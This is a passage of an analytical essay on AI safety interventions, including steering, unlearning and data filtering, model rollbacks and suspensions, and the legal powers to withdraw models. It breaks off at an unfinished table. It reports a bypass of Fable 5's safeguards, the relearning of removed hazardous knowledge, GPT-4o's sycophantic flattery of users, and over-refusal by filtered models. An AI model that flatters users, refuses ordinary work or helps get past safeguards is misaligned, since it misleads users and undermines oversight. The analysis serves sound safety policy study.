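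The reply is fair, but a forecast that gets the direction wrong for a quarter to a third of the effects it flags can't replace testing. An operator can still use it to choose which behaviours to test first, which is useful when there are dozens.

### Steering compared with a classifier

Steering can be quicker to build than a classifier. In Canesse and colleagues' tests, the basic refusal direction required only 100 harmless prompts, each with a refusing and a complying ending. Constitutional Classifiers need written rules, many generated examples and a training run. But finding a safe steering strength takes time, and the strength that suits one model may not suit the next. Canesse and colleagues chose strengths ranging from 0.25 for Mistral 7B to 550 for Gemma 3 4B. A classifier that reads only text can at least work with a new model before anyone adjusts the classifier.

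Steering and classifiers are both easy to reverse because neither changes the model's weights. An operator can turn either one off and get the original model back. A bad steering setting may stay in place longer than a bad classifier, though, because its effects are harder to notice.

When a classifier blocks a request, the operator can tell the user and record the event. Steering every request produces no such event, so it has the same drawback for users as Fable 5's hidden limits, which could have used steering. With conditional steering, the operator could show a notice whenever the condition is met. The operator could also publish a general notice that it steers the model, but this wouldn't help anyone tell which answers steering had made worse.

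Steering also requires access to the model's weights as it runs, as does a probe that reads activations. A business that buys access to Claude through Anthropic's servers can put its own text classifier in front of Claude but can't steer the model. Someone who downloads a public model can steer it freely, and can just as easily run it without the developer's steering.

Conditional steering relies on a detector, and once the detector has identified a harmful request, a standard refusal or a fallback to a weaker model is simpler and more predictable than steering the model towards refusal. Steering is more useful when the operator wants the model to answer differently rather than refuse, or when no single message is harmful. For example, in a long conversation that slowly encourages a user's delusions, a classifier might find nothing to block in any one message, but a cap on the assistant axis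 could keep the replies sensible without ending the conversation.

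## Removing knowledge from a model's weights

Classifiers and steering control how a model uses its knowledge, but they leave the knowledge in place. If the model lacked dangerous knowledge, someone who got past every other safeguard would still get no dangerous help. A developer can try to remove such knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning, or keep it out during the original training. Both methods matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the developer can't enforce its other safeguards on those copies.

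### How unlearning works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), one of the most widely used unlearning methods. RMU needs a "forget set" of text on the dangerous subject and a "retain set" of ordinary text. For biology, the paper's forget set was research papers on hazardous topics, and its retain set was Wikipedia articles.

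Let *h*(*t*) be the activations that the model computes for a token *t* at one chosen layer, and *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) the activations of the original model at the same point. Further training then reduces the sum of two terms:

*L<sub>forget</sub>* = average over hazardous tokens of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c*·*u*‖²

*L<sub>retain</sub>* = average over ordinary tokens of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*)‖²

*L* = *L<sub>forget</sub>* + *α*·*L<sub>retain</sub>*

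The vector *u* is a fixed random vector of length 1, and *c* sets how far to push the activations along it. The first term is smallest when every hazardous token produces the same activations, *c*·*u*. As *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) explains, the later layers then receive the same input whatever the text was about, so the model has to give different questions the same answer or none. The second term penalises any change to the activations on ordinary text.

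The weight *α* trades the two off. Suppose a hazardous token and an ordinary one had identical activations *h*<sub>0</sub>. The best compromise would be

*h* = (*c*·*u* + *α*·*h*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + *α*)

The smallest model in the study had an *α* of 1,200, which would move both tokens only 1/1,201 of the way to the target, so the model would forget almost nothing. With *α* at 1, both would move halfway, and the model's performance would fall as much on ordinary text as on hazardous text. RMU can therefore work only where the model already represents the two kinds of text differently. It also does nothing to protect performance on harmless text that is missing from the retain set, and a virology textbook looks much more like the forget set than a typical Wikipedia article does.

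To measure the effect, Li and colleagues wrote the WMDP benchmark, whose multiple-choice questions cover knowledge closely related to weapons work but leave out the most sensitive details. Random guessing would score about 25%. The table gives scores before and after RMU.

| Test | Zephyr 7B | Yi 34B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% → 31.2% | 75.3% → 30.7% | 74.8% → 34.0% |
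| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% → 28.2% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1% → 57.1% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 68.2% → 67.1% |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1% → 63.2% | 88.9% → 84.0% | 82.6% → 81.3% |
| MMLU virology | 52.4% → 25.9% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 50.0% → 34.3% |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0% → 45.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% | 80.0% → 58.0% |

The overall MMLU score fell by only one or two points, but two of the three models did no better than guessing at introductory virology. MMLU has 57 subjects, so if each counted equally, Yi's losses of 35 points in virology and 38 in computer security would together lower its average by only 1.3 points, even though a virology student would find the model useless.

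Li and colleagues also wrote questions on chemical weapons, but they did not try to remove that knowledge from the model because they doubted the benefit would outweigh the damage to its general abilities.

These models are old now, and newer methods score somewhat better. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower hazard scores than RMU on Yi 34B and Llama 3 8B, with slightly higher MMLU scores. Making the removal last has been harder than improving these scores.

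### Whether the knowledge comes back

Li and colleagues found that further training on cybersecurity text restored a model's score on cybersecurity questions after RMU, their unlearning method, had lowered it. RMU had changed only three layers, and they conceded that it might obscure knowledge more than remove it. They designed it for companies that keep their weights private and can apply unlearning as the last step before offering a model to the public.

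Training on unrelated material can have the same effect. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained unlearned models on standard instruction data with the life-science material removed. RMU had cut the WMDP biology score of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, from 83.2% to 44.1%, and the instruction training raised it back to 78.3%. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that this happens because unlearning tends to switch on dormant parameters that suppress the knowledge, and later training undoes the suppression.

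Companies routinely train downloaded models on their own documents, and one that did so could restore hazardous knowledge without intending to or ever finding out.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can instead leave the hazardous text out of the original training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this on models with 6.9 billion weights. A program searched every document for terms from a blocklist and flagged those with two or more. The rest, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. In the strict version, the team discarded every flagged document. In the milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents for the last stage of training and kept some, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

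The filtered models did no better than chance when they judged each possible answer to a hazard question separately, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Ordinary further training did not restore the hazardous knowledge. The filtered models also resisted deliberate attempts to restore it, for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

The evidence on neighbouring subjects is weaker. The team used high-school and college biology questions to check that harmless biology had survived. It left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with the hazard questions, and excluded them from the general test too. This is a sensible way to measure unrelated knowledge, but it omits the kind of subject in which RMU did most damage.

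Filters also flag harmless documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. No user will notice or complain when a harmless paper is missing from the training data.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reduced this waste by removing words and phrases (token filtering) instead of whole documents. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the related subject to protect. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering damaged biology less than document filtering did. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing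 power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. In multiple-choice tests, the token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology, and about the same as one in other subjects.

The filtered models sometimes answered common health questions with fluent nonsense, such as that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". Such answers would frustrate an attacker but could mislead an ordinary user, so filtered models still need to learn when to refuse. After the same refusal training, the best token-filtered model refused health questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, with no noticeable increase on other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, so crude filtering can lead to over-refusal far outside the subject it removed.

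Studies from late 2026 suggest that removal is less durable than earlier work indicated. *DETER* (2026) also removed medical knowledge, from models of up to about a billion weights, and compared filtering with a stronger method that also trains the model against medical text from the start. Undoing the stronger method took about 20 times as much further training as undoing filtering, but this was still only 0.01% of the amount of text in the original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that filtering could be reversed with relatively few resources in models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text.

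These results don't flatly contradict *Deep Ignorance*. *DETER* measured how soon a model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, while *Deep Ignorance* measured answers to hazard questions. A model might regain a field's style and vocabulary well before it regains the facts. Still, developers shouldn't assume that filtering is equally durable for every kind of knowledge.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

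Filtering leaves the developer with only one model, which lacks the hazardous knowledge. If that knowledge were stored in a separate part of the network, the developer could keep the complete model and release a version without that part.

Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model of 254 million weights, aiming to remove the knowledge in Wikipedia's biology articles. They set aside a small part of each layer for biology. During training, articles labelled as biology could change only that part. For some of the other articles, they switched that part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. After training, they set the biology part to zero. Reaching the same general ability took 5–6% more compute than normal training. Restoring the biology knowledge took seven times as much further training as it did after RMU, and about as much as it did after strict filtering.

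This method tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. In a smaller experiment, the team taught a model English and Spanish and treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove. Even when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the network outside the Spanish part learned no more Spanish than it would normally have learned from 2% of that unlabelled text. Once the Spanish part had begun to specialise, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed that part too.

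*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several removable modules, so one model can stand in for five models trained on differently filtered data. An operator could switch on a virology module for a vetted virologist and leave it off for everyone else.

Both methods require training from scratch, but Jin and colleagues applied the idea to finished models with a method called REX. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks (the experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.5 has 256 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. Jin and colleagues added eight new experts to each layer, trained only these on hazardous text, and trained the original experts to handle general text without them. They then deleted the new experts and used a light round of RMU to clean up what remained. The table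 gives their biology results for Qwen3.5.

| Version | WMDP biology | MMLU | WMDP biology after instruction training | MMLU after instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| REX, new experts kept | 80.8% | 80.1% | 81.7% | 80.7% |
| REX, new experts deleted | 32.4% | 77.2% | 42.8% | 78.7% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 82.4% | 78.3% | 82.0% |

The complete version keeps nearly all the hazardous knowledge, so a developer could offer it to approved researchers. The public version looks much more durable than RMU. Its score of 42.8% may even overstate its knowledge, because O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on these questions.

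Jin and colleagues state that deleting the experts lowers the MMLU score by less than three points, but this compares the two REX versions with each other. The public version scored 5.2 points below the original Qwen3.5. Across the three models they tested, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57–75% of the fall, although they make up 15% of the questions. For Qwen3.5, that works out to a loss of roughly 20 to 26 points in those subjects. RMU alone did not measurably lower the average score, but it also removed less knowledge.

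The comparison of durability also favours REX because the team kept the new experts in place during the instruction training, where they could absorb any hazardous knowledge, and deleted them afterwards. This is good evidence that a developer can keep training its own model safely, but weaker evidence about further training by people who download the public version, which no longer has those experts. Even under these favourable conditions, the biology score of another model, Intern-S2, rose from 29.6% to 55.0%.

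### Separating dangerous biology from useful biology

All these methods assume that dangerous knowledge can be separated from useful knowledge. This seems true for subjects far from the dangerous ones. A model can lose most of its hazardous biology knowledge and remain about as good at history or law. Even college biology scores fell by no more than five points in Li and colleagues' tests.

The assumption looks doubtful for subjects closer to the hazard. Google's Gemma 4 scored 60.4% on the ten biology and health subjects after RMU had removed hazardous biology, and 59.8% after REX had removed it to a similar depth. The two methods work very differently, so the nearly identical scores suggest that much of the damage comes from the overlap between hazardous biology and these subjects, not from a flaw in either method.

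Neighbouring subjects also depend on each other during training. When Shilov and colleagues filtered out only articles labelled as biology, their model got worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science, although the training data still included every article on those subjects. Li and colleagues found that harmless biology papers, which they had collected as a retain set, helped the model relearn what it was supposed to forget, so RMU worked better with unrelated text. In *DETER*, limiting suppression to medical words did less damage to biology but made the medical knowledge easier to restore. If that holds generally, a developer has to give up some durability for each gain in precision.

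Token filtering shows that better labels reduce the damage, and these methods may still improve, but no labelling technique can remove the overlap that comes from how the hazard is defined. Of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, 228 are about viral vectors, the modified viruses that gene therapists use to carry genes into cells. Li and colleagues included them because they thought that wide public access to this knowledge would bring little benefit and could do harm. That may be right for the general public, but for gene therapists, even perfect removal of everything the benchmark counts as hazardous would be a serious loss.

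It therefore seems realistic to remove advanced virology from a model, with some damage to the rest of biology and medicine, but not to remove only the dangerous part of virology. A developer that reports the damage from removal should give separate scores for the nearest subjects.

### When removal is proportionate

Removal targets a narrow subject, but everyone who uses that copy of the model loses access to the knowledge, including vetted experts. It is also slow to correct. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology block within about two months by retraining a classifier. By contrast, a company that had filtered biology out of the training data would have to train a new model or try to teach the old one the missing material, and Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that teaching it later may work less well. Unlearning is easier to reverse if the developer has kept the original weights.

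For a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, a classifier that meets the adequacy bar is therefore usually less disruptive. Removal can still be a useful second layer, especially if the developer can serve experts a complete version. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues point out that a company could instead give trusted users of a filtered model access to a database of dual-use research and withhold the database from everyone else, since their filtered models could still use biological information when it was in the prompt.

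With open weights, the same property is a weakness, because anyone who has a hazardous document can ask the model to explain it. Circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, made the models worse at using such documents. Combining it with filtering worked better than either alone, but no defence in the study withstood every combination of attacks.

The developer of an open-weight model has few alternatives to removing hazardous knowledge before release. It can publish the model intact or keep the weights private, which prevents researchers and businesses from running their own copies. If publishing the model intact would be too dangerous, removal is less disruptive than keeping the weights private, even if it makes the model poor at virology.

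Whether removal is also adequate depends on whom the developer needs to stop. Filtering is probably enough to prevent casual misuse and accidental recovery through ordinary training, but RMU by itself isn't reliably enough even for that. No published result comes close to showing that removal would stop a well-funded group with its own biologists and data. The experiments also used stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, mostly in models far smaller than the best open-weight ones. A developer worried about a well-funded group of this kind would have to keep the weights private, since it can't add a stronger safeguard to copies that people have already downloaded.

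## Withdrawing a feature or a whole model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can always stop providing it. It can also return to an earlier version or limit one feature instead of withdrawing the whole model. A government can go further and block a service throughout a country. The table gives an example of each step.

| Step | Example | Time to take effect | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
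| Rolling back to an earlier version | GPT-4o, April 2025 | About a day | Every other improvement in the update |
| Limiting or disabling a feature | Grok's image editing, January 2026 | Days, in stages | Harmless uses of the feature |
| Suspending a model | Fable 5, June 2026 | Hours | Every other use of that model |
| Banning a service in one country | ChatGPT in Italy, April 2023 | About a day | The whole service, except for people who get round the ban |

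### Rolling back a flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's response. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

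The rollback also removed changes with no obvious faults, such as better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had caused the flattery in combination. Identifying which to remove would have taken more testing, whereas a rollback required no diagnosis. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a week of investigation would have exposed many people to the faulty version. Users lost little from the rollback because it returned them to a model they had used a few days earlier.

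A rollback becomes more disruptive as businesses adapt their products to the new version. An operator may also fail to notice that it needs one. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. If the company had judged the rollback by user ratings alone, it might have concluded that removing the flattery made the model worse.

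### Limits on Grok's image editing

In January 2026, people on the social network X were using xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. X first restricted image generation on the network to paying subscribers. Within about a week, it announced a block for all users, including subscribers, on edits that showed real people in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia meanwhile blocked Grok altogether. Both restored access within about a month, after X had added or promised safeguards.

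The restriction to subscribers was poorly matched to the harm. It stopped free users from making harmless pictures but still let anyone who paid make the harmful edits, although paying users are at least easier to identify. Blocking the harmful edits was narrower and addressed more of the problem. The national blocks cut off everyone in the country from Grok's other functions too, including answering questions in text. They may have been useful mainly for putting pressure on the company over one feature, in which case millions of people lost the whole service to give a government leverage.

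### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence for any export of the two models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that day. Its other models stayed available.

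The letter cited a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. The immediate cause was the report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes that bypass as far more serious than Anthropic does. In its account, Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the underlying model's full hacking abilities, and a senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's reluctance to address the problem. A source close to the company replied that the first call had included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

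In Anthropic's tests, weaker models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small and much older Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the bypass, but many outside experts agreed with the company. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* reports that 54 security specialists asked the government to lift the order two days after it was issued. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) counted nearly 150 signatories by 16 June. According to SC Media, the signatories argued in their letter that models of this class are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They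 considered it dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders while adversaries were advancing rapidly, and they asked for an open and scientific process for judging AI risks in future.

The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Mythos returned first even though it has fewer safeguards than Fable. The government could name every organisation that would use Mythos, whereas anybody can sign up for Fable.

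Four days later the department withdrew the controls entirely. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong people, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique but flags harmless coding work more often. At first, most subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on it. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints within days that the model had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions, though it had blocked such questions since its launch.

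### A narrow order with a blunt effect

Americans lost access to the models too, because an operator can limit a restriction to certain people only if it can identify them. A bank could probably have complied with a nationality rule within hours, because it already holds its customers' identity documents.

The order was also broader than its stated reason. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation cited in the order concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. An order limited to those countries would have spared users in Canada or Japan, and Anthropic could have enforced it roughly by location. Users could have evaded it with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else. A military intelligence service would know how to do that, so the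 government could argue that a ban by location would have been inadequate.

Two other options seem more promising. The government could have exempted known US organisations on the first day instead of after two weeks. Anthropic could also have kept Fable 5 running and sent all software work to Opus 4.8 until the better classifier was ready. Programmers would have lost the new model, but people using it to write or translate would have kept it. The company may not have been able to build this crude filter in the 90 minutes it says it was given, but a few days would probably have been enough.

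The best argument for the suspension is that officials did not know on 12 June how far the bypass extended. If they believed it opened up all of the model's hacking abilities, switching the model off was the only quick step that was certain to work. That could justify a suspension of a few days, but the argument weakened as test results came in. In its first statement, Anthropic reported on the day of the order that other public models could find the same flaws. By Anthropic's account, researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre later examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

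A wider review might have raised these alternatives sooner. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. On the public evidence, the suspension lasted longer than necessary, although the government may have had information it did not release.

### What the suspension cost programmers

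The suspension affected everyone at once for reasons unrelated to their work, which makes it a useful natural experiment. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable. The study measured the share of their pull requests (proposed code changes) on the public site GitHub that somebody accepted, or merged, within seven days. It estimated the effect of access to Fable as

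effect = (change in Fable users' merge rate) − (change in other users' merge rate)

where each change is the rate while Fable was available minus the rate during the suspension. Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected all programmers on the same days, such as a public holiday.

Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could easily be zero. Fable users did not slow down during the suspension. They opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. Most had moved to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on a leading coding benchmark. Hua suggests that the older model can do most of the tasks people give to agents.

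The study can't rule out a moderate loss, because the merge rate had little room to rise. Before the release, these programmers merged about 93% of their pull requests within a week. The top of the confidence interval, 4.3 points, would be more than half of the remaining 7 points. Programmers also merged 95% of a sample of requests themselves, so a merge shows that the programmer was satisfied but is weak evidence of the code's quality. The data don't directly measure hours worked, so programmers might have reached the same result with more effort if Opus needed more correction than Fable.

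The timing also limited the disruption. Nobody had used Fable 5 for more than three days, so few businesses could have built products that depended on it. Suspending it six months later might have caused far more disruption.

This study doesn't cover some of the people with the most to lose. Axios reports that allied countries' cyber capabilities suffered from the loss of the two models. William Wright, who runs a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that such an abrupt cut-off would cause huge logistical problems for partners in critical industries. Neither account includes figures. A security team using Mythos 5 to look for flaws may not have been able to do the same work with Opus 4.8, so the study's result for ordinary programmers can't be assumed to apply to security teams.

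After the suspension, many users either never went back to Fable 5 or used it less. It appeared in 82% of the Fable group's Claude-assisted pull requests before the suspension and 27% in the two weeks after its return. The extra false positives, the usage limits and the end of the novelty could each explain part of the drop.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, looked for customers who left Anthropic altogether, using traffic figures from OpenRouter, a service through which developers can reach models from many companies. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's release to 17.6% in the last full week of the suspension, while the share of the Chinese model family GLM rose from nothing to 6.7%. These figures exaggerate the change. In the post's daily counts, an older GLM model already had nearly 2% of the traffic in early June, so the family's share rose from about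 2% to about 7%. The market was also growing, and Anthropic's traffic at the end of June was more than a fifth higher than in the week before Fable came out.

The suspension may not have caused the shift to GLM either. GLM's developer announced a new version, GLM-5.2, on 16 June at a tenth of Fable's price, and the new version would presumably have attracted customers anyway.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

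Italy's ban on ChatGPT was an earlier natural experiment. The country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 because it saw no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train the model. It lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Three studies compared Italian programmers on GitHub with programmers in neighbouring or similar countries and reached different conclusions.

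Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 users and found that the output of Italian developers fell by about 50% for two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. They measured output by software releases, meaning versions ready for other people to install. The ban lowered a developer's chance of publishing a release on a given day from about 2.4% to about 1.2%. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of activity showed no clear change.

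A year later, the same economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It covered over 36,000 users and compared the four working days after the ban with four days in the week before. They found no effect on overall output. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two days, and owners accepted more of their code. Perhaps ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down with its mistakes, or distracting them. Experienced programmers closed fewer issues, which are the reports of bugs or small jobs that make up much routine work.

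Four days may be too short to see how people adjust. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered the whole four-week ban, plus the eight weeks before and the four weeks after, for 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, measured by new projects, saved changes and pull requests. It also reduced the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. In this study beginners had gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, which contradicts the 2024 finding that they did better without it. The longer period makes this study's estimate a better guide to the effect of a month-long ban, but it still comes from one country's ban on a 2023 chatbot.

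Many Italians tried to get round the ban. On the first working day, the share of Google searches about VPNs was 52 percentage points higher than expected on Google's scale, and it averaged 21 points higher over the week. The use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9%. Evasion particularly undermines a ban meant to protect privacy, because people who got round it presumably kept giving OpenAI their data. A VPN would not have restored access to Fable 5, because Anthropic had switched it off everywhere. A global suspension is harder to evade than a national ban, but it cuts off users in every country.

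In *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT*, legal scholars Pollicino and De Gregorio questioned the ban's effectiveness and proportionality. Programmers, at least, could still use other AI tools, such as GitHub Copilot, throughout the ban, which helps explain why the studies found modest effects.

### How much harm moves elsewhere

A withdrawal reduces harm only by what people can't do with some other tool. Let *a* be the share of a certain harm that a measure stops on one model, and *s* the share of that stopped harm that people go on to cause by other means. The share that the measure really removes is

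*R* = *a*(1 − *s*)

Suppose criminals use a model for 100 harmful tasks a month, and other public models could do 90 of them equally well. Switching the model off would remove only 10% of the harm, because the criminals could do those 90 tasks elsewhere. A classifier that blocked 95% of the ten tasks that no other model can do would remove 9.5% of the harm, and everyone else could keep using the model. If an adequate measure had to remove at least 20% of the harm, nothing done to this model alone would be adequate.

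Legitimate users also lose less when they can switch to another model. Ordinary programmers moved to Opus 4.8 with little measured loss, but people who needed abilities that only Mythos 5 had could not have replaced it. A withdrawal therefore makes most sense when attackers depend on the model's special abilities and legitimate users don't. The technique in Amazon's report was nearly the reverse case, because attackers could do the same with at least three other models, while defenders lost everything else that Fable and Mythos offered.

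Users may also move to a model with weaker protection. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it unmonitored, whereas Anthropic can use its records of Fable 5's traffic to detect and shut down successful attacks. An attacker who switches from Fable to a private copy of GLM may be slightly worse equipped but is much harder to catch. If enough attackers did this, *R* could understate the damage because it doesn't include the loss of monitoring.

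The substitution argument, taken too far, would excuse everyone. If five companies offered the same dangerous help, each could truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would achieve nothing, even though withdrawing all five would end the problem. A government has less excuse than a single company because it can regulate all domestic companies together. In June 2026 the government acted against one company but allowed the other models that found the same flaws to stay on the market. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. That would be a reason to choose a better standard rather than apply this one to a single company.

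The formula works best for harm that someone is trying to cause. Few of the people whom GPT-4o flattered into bad decisions were looking for a sycophantic chatbot, and most presumably did not look for another after the rollback. In such cases *s* is close to zero, so withdrawing the faulty version removes nearly all the harm it was causing.

### Legal powers to withdraw a model

The US order rested on export law, but it is doubtful that using Fable 5 from abroad counts as an export. A user receives the model's answers, but not its weights or source code. As Harvard Law Review explains, the export regulations require a "release" of technology, and the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can train a copy of a model on enough of its answers. But the regulations exempt compiled software from the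 rule on releases to foreigners inside the US, even though an expert can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, and the department withdrew the controls a week later.

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes withdrawal, which stops further supply of an AI system, from recall, which also takes it back from existing users or disables it for them. For general-purpose models such as Fable 5, Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover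 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 93 allows these requests only where they are "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can demand steps to reduce a risk only if its evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The article doesn't repeat that condition for withdrawal, so a literal reading might make it easier for the Commission to have a model withdrawn than to have it made safer. The general principle of proportionality, which the court applied in *Fedesa*, also binds the Commission and should prevent that result. The court may still defer to the Commission on technical questions, as it did to the legislature on hormones.

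Separate rules cover finished AI systems, such as a chatbot or a medical product built on a model. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The EU's general regulation on market surveillance (2019/1020), which also applies to AI systems, has a clearer necessity test. It provides for withdrawing or recalling a product that presents a serious risk when no other effective means would eliminate that risk. Authorities must state their exact grounds and, except in an emergency, give the company at least ten working days to respond before they act. Anthropic had neither protection in June, since the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and took effect at once.

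Data protection law also lets national authorities ban a company from processing personal data, temporarily or permanently, a power Italy used in 2023. The regulation's preamble says that the authorities' measures should be necessary and proportionate. Courts have said little so far about how this applies to chatbots. The Court of Rome annulled a later Italian order against OpenAI in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds, without examining the alleged violations, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026).

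## Choosing the least disruptive adequate response

A regulator who may order only "necessary and appropriate" measures needs some way of comparing them, and so does a company that wants to hold itself to the same standard. The procedure below turns the legal test into steps for an AI system:

1. Describe the harm. Write down who could do what with the system that they couldn't do without it. "Cyber misuse" is too vague to measure, but "people with no training getting working ransomware" is specific enough.
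2. Set the adequacy bar before anyone estimates what the options would cost.
3. List the options, including combinations and temporary measures.
4. Drop every option that misses the bar.
5. Estimate the collateral cost of the rest, for the hardest-hit group as well as on average.
6. Take the cheapest. If even that one would do more damage than it prevents, look for others or accept the harm.
7. Fix a date for review, and decide now which measurement will settle whether the intervention continues.

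People tend to do step 3 badly because they consider only what they can do to the model. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that a government can also protect the likely targets. If a jailbreak helps attackers break into hospital computers, the government can help hospitals secure them, which places no burden on the model's users.

### A worked example

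The numbers in this example are invented. A service handles a million legitimate sessions a day, and a few users are misusing one of its features. One unit of disruption is one legitimate session lost completely. A legitimate session that a filter diverts to a weaker model counts as 0.3 units, because the user still gets an answer.

| Option | Misuse stopped | Legitimate sessions affected per day | Cost per day |
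|---|---|---|---|
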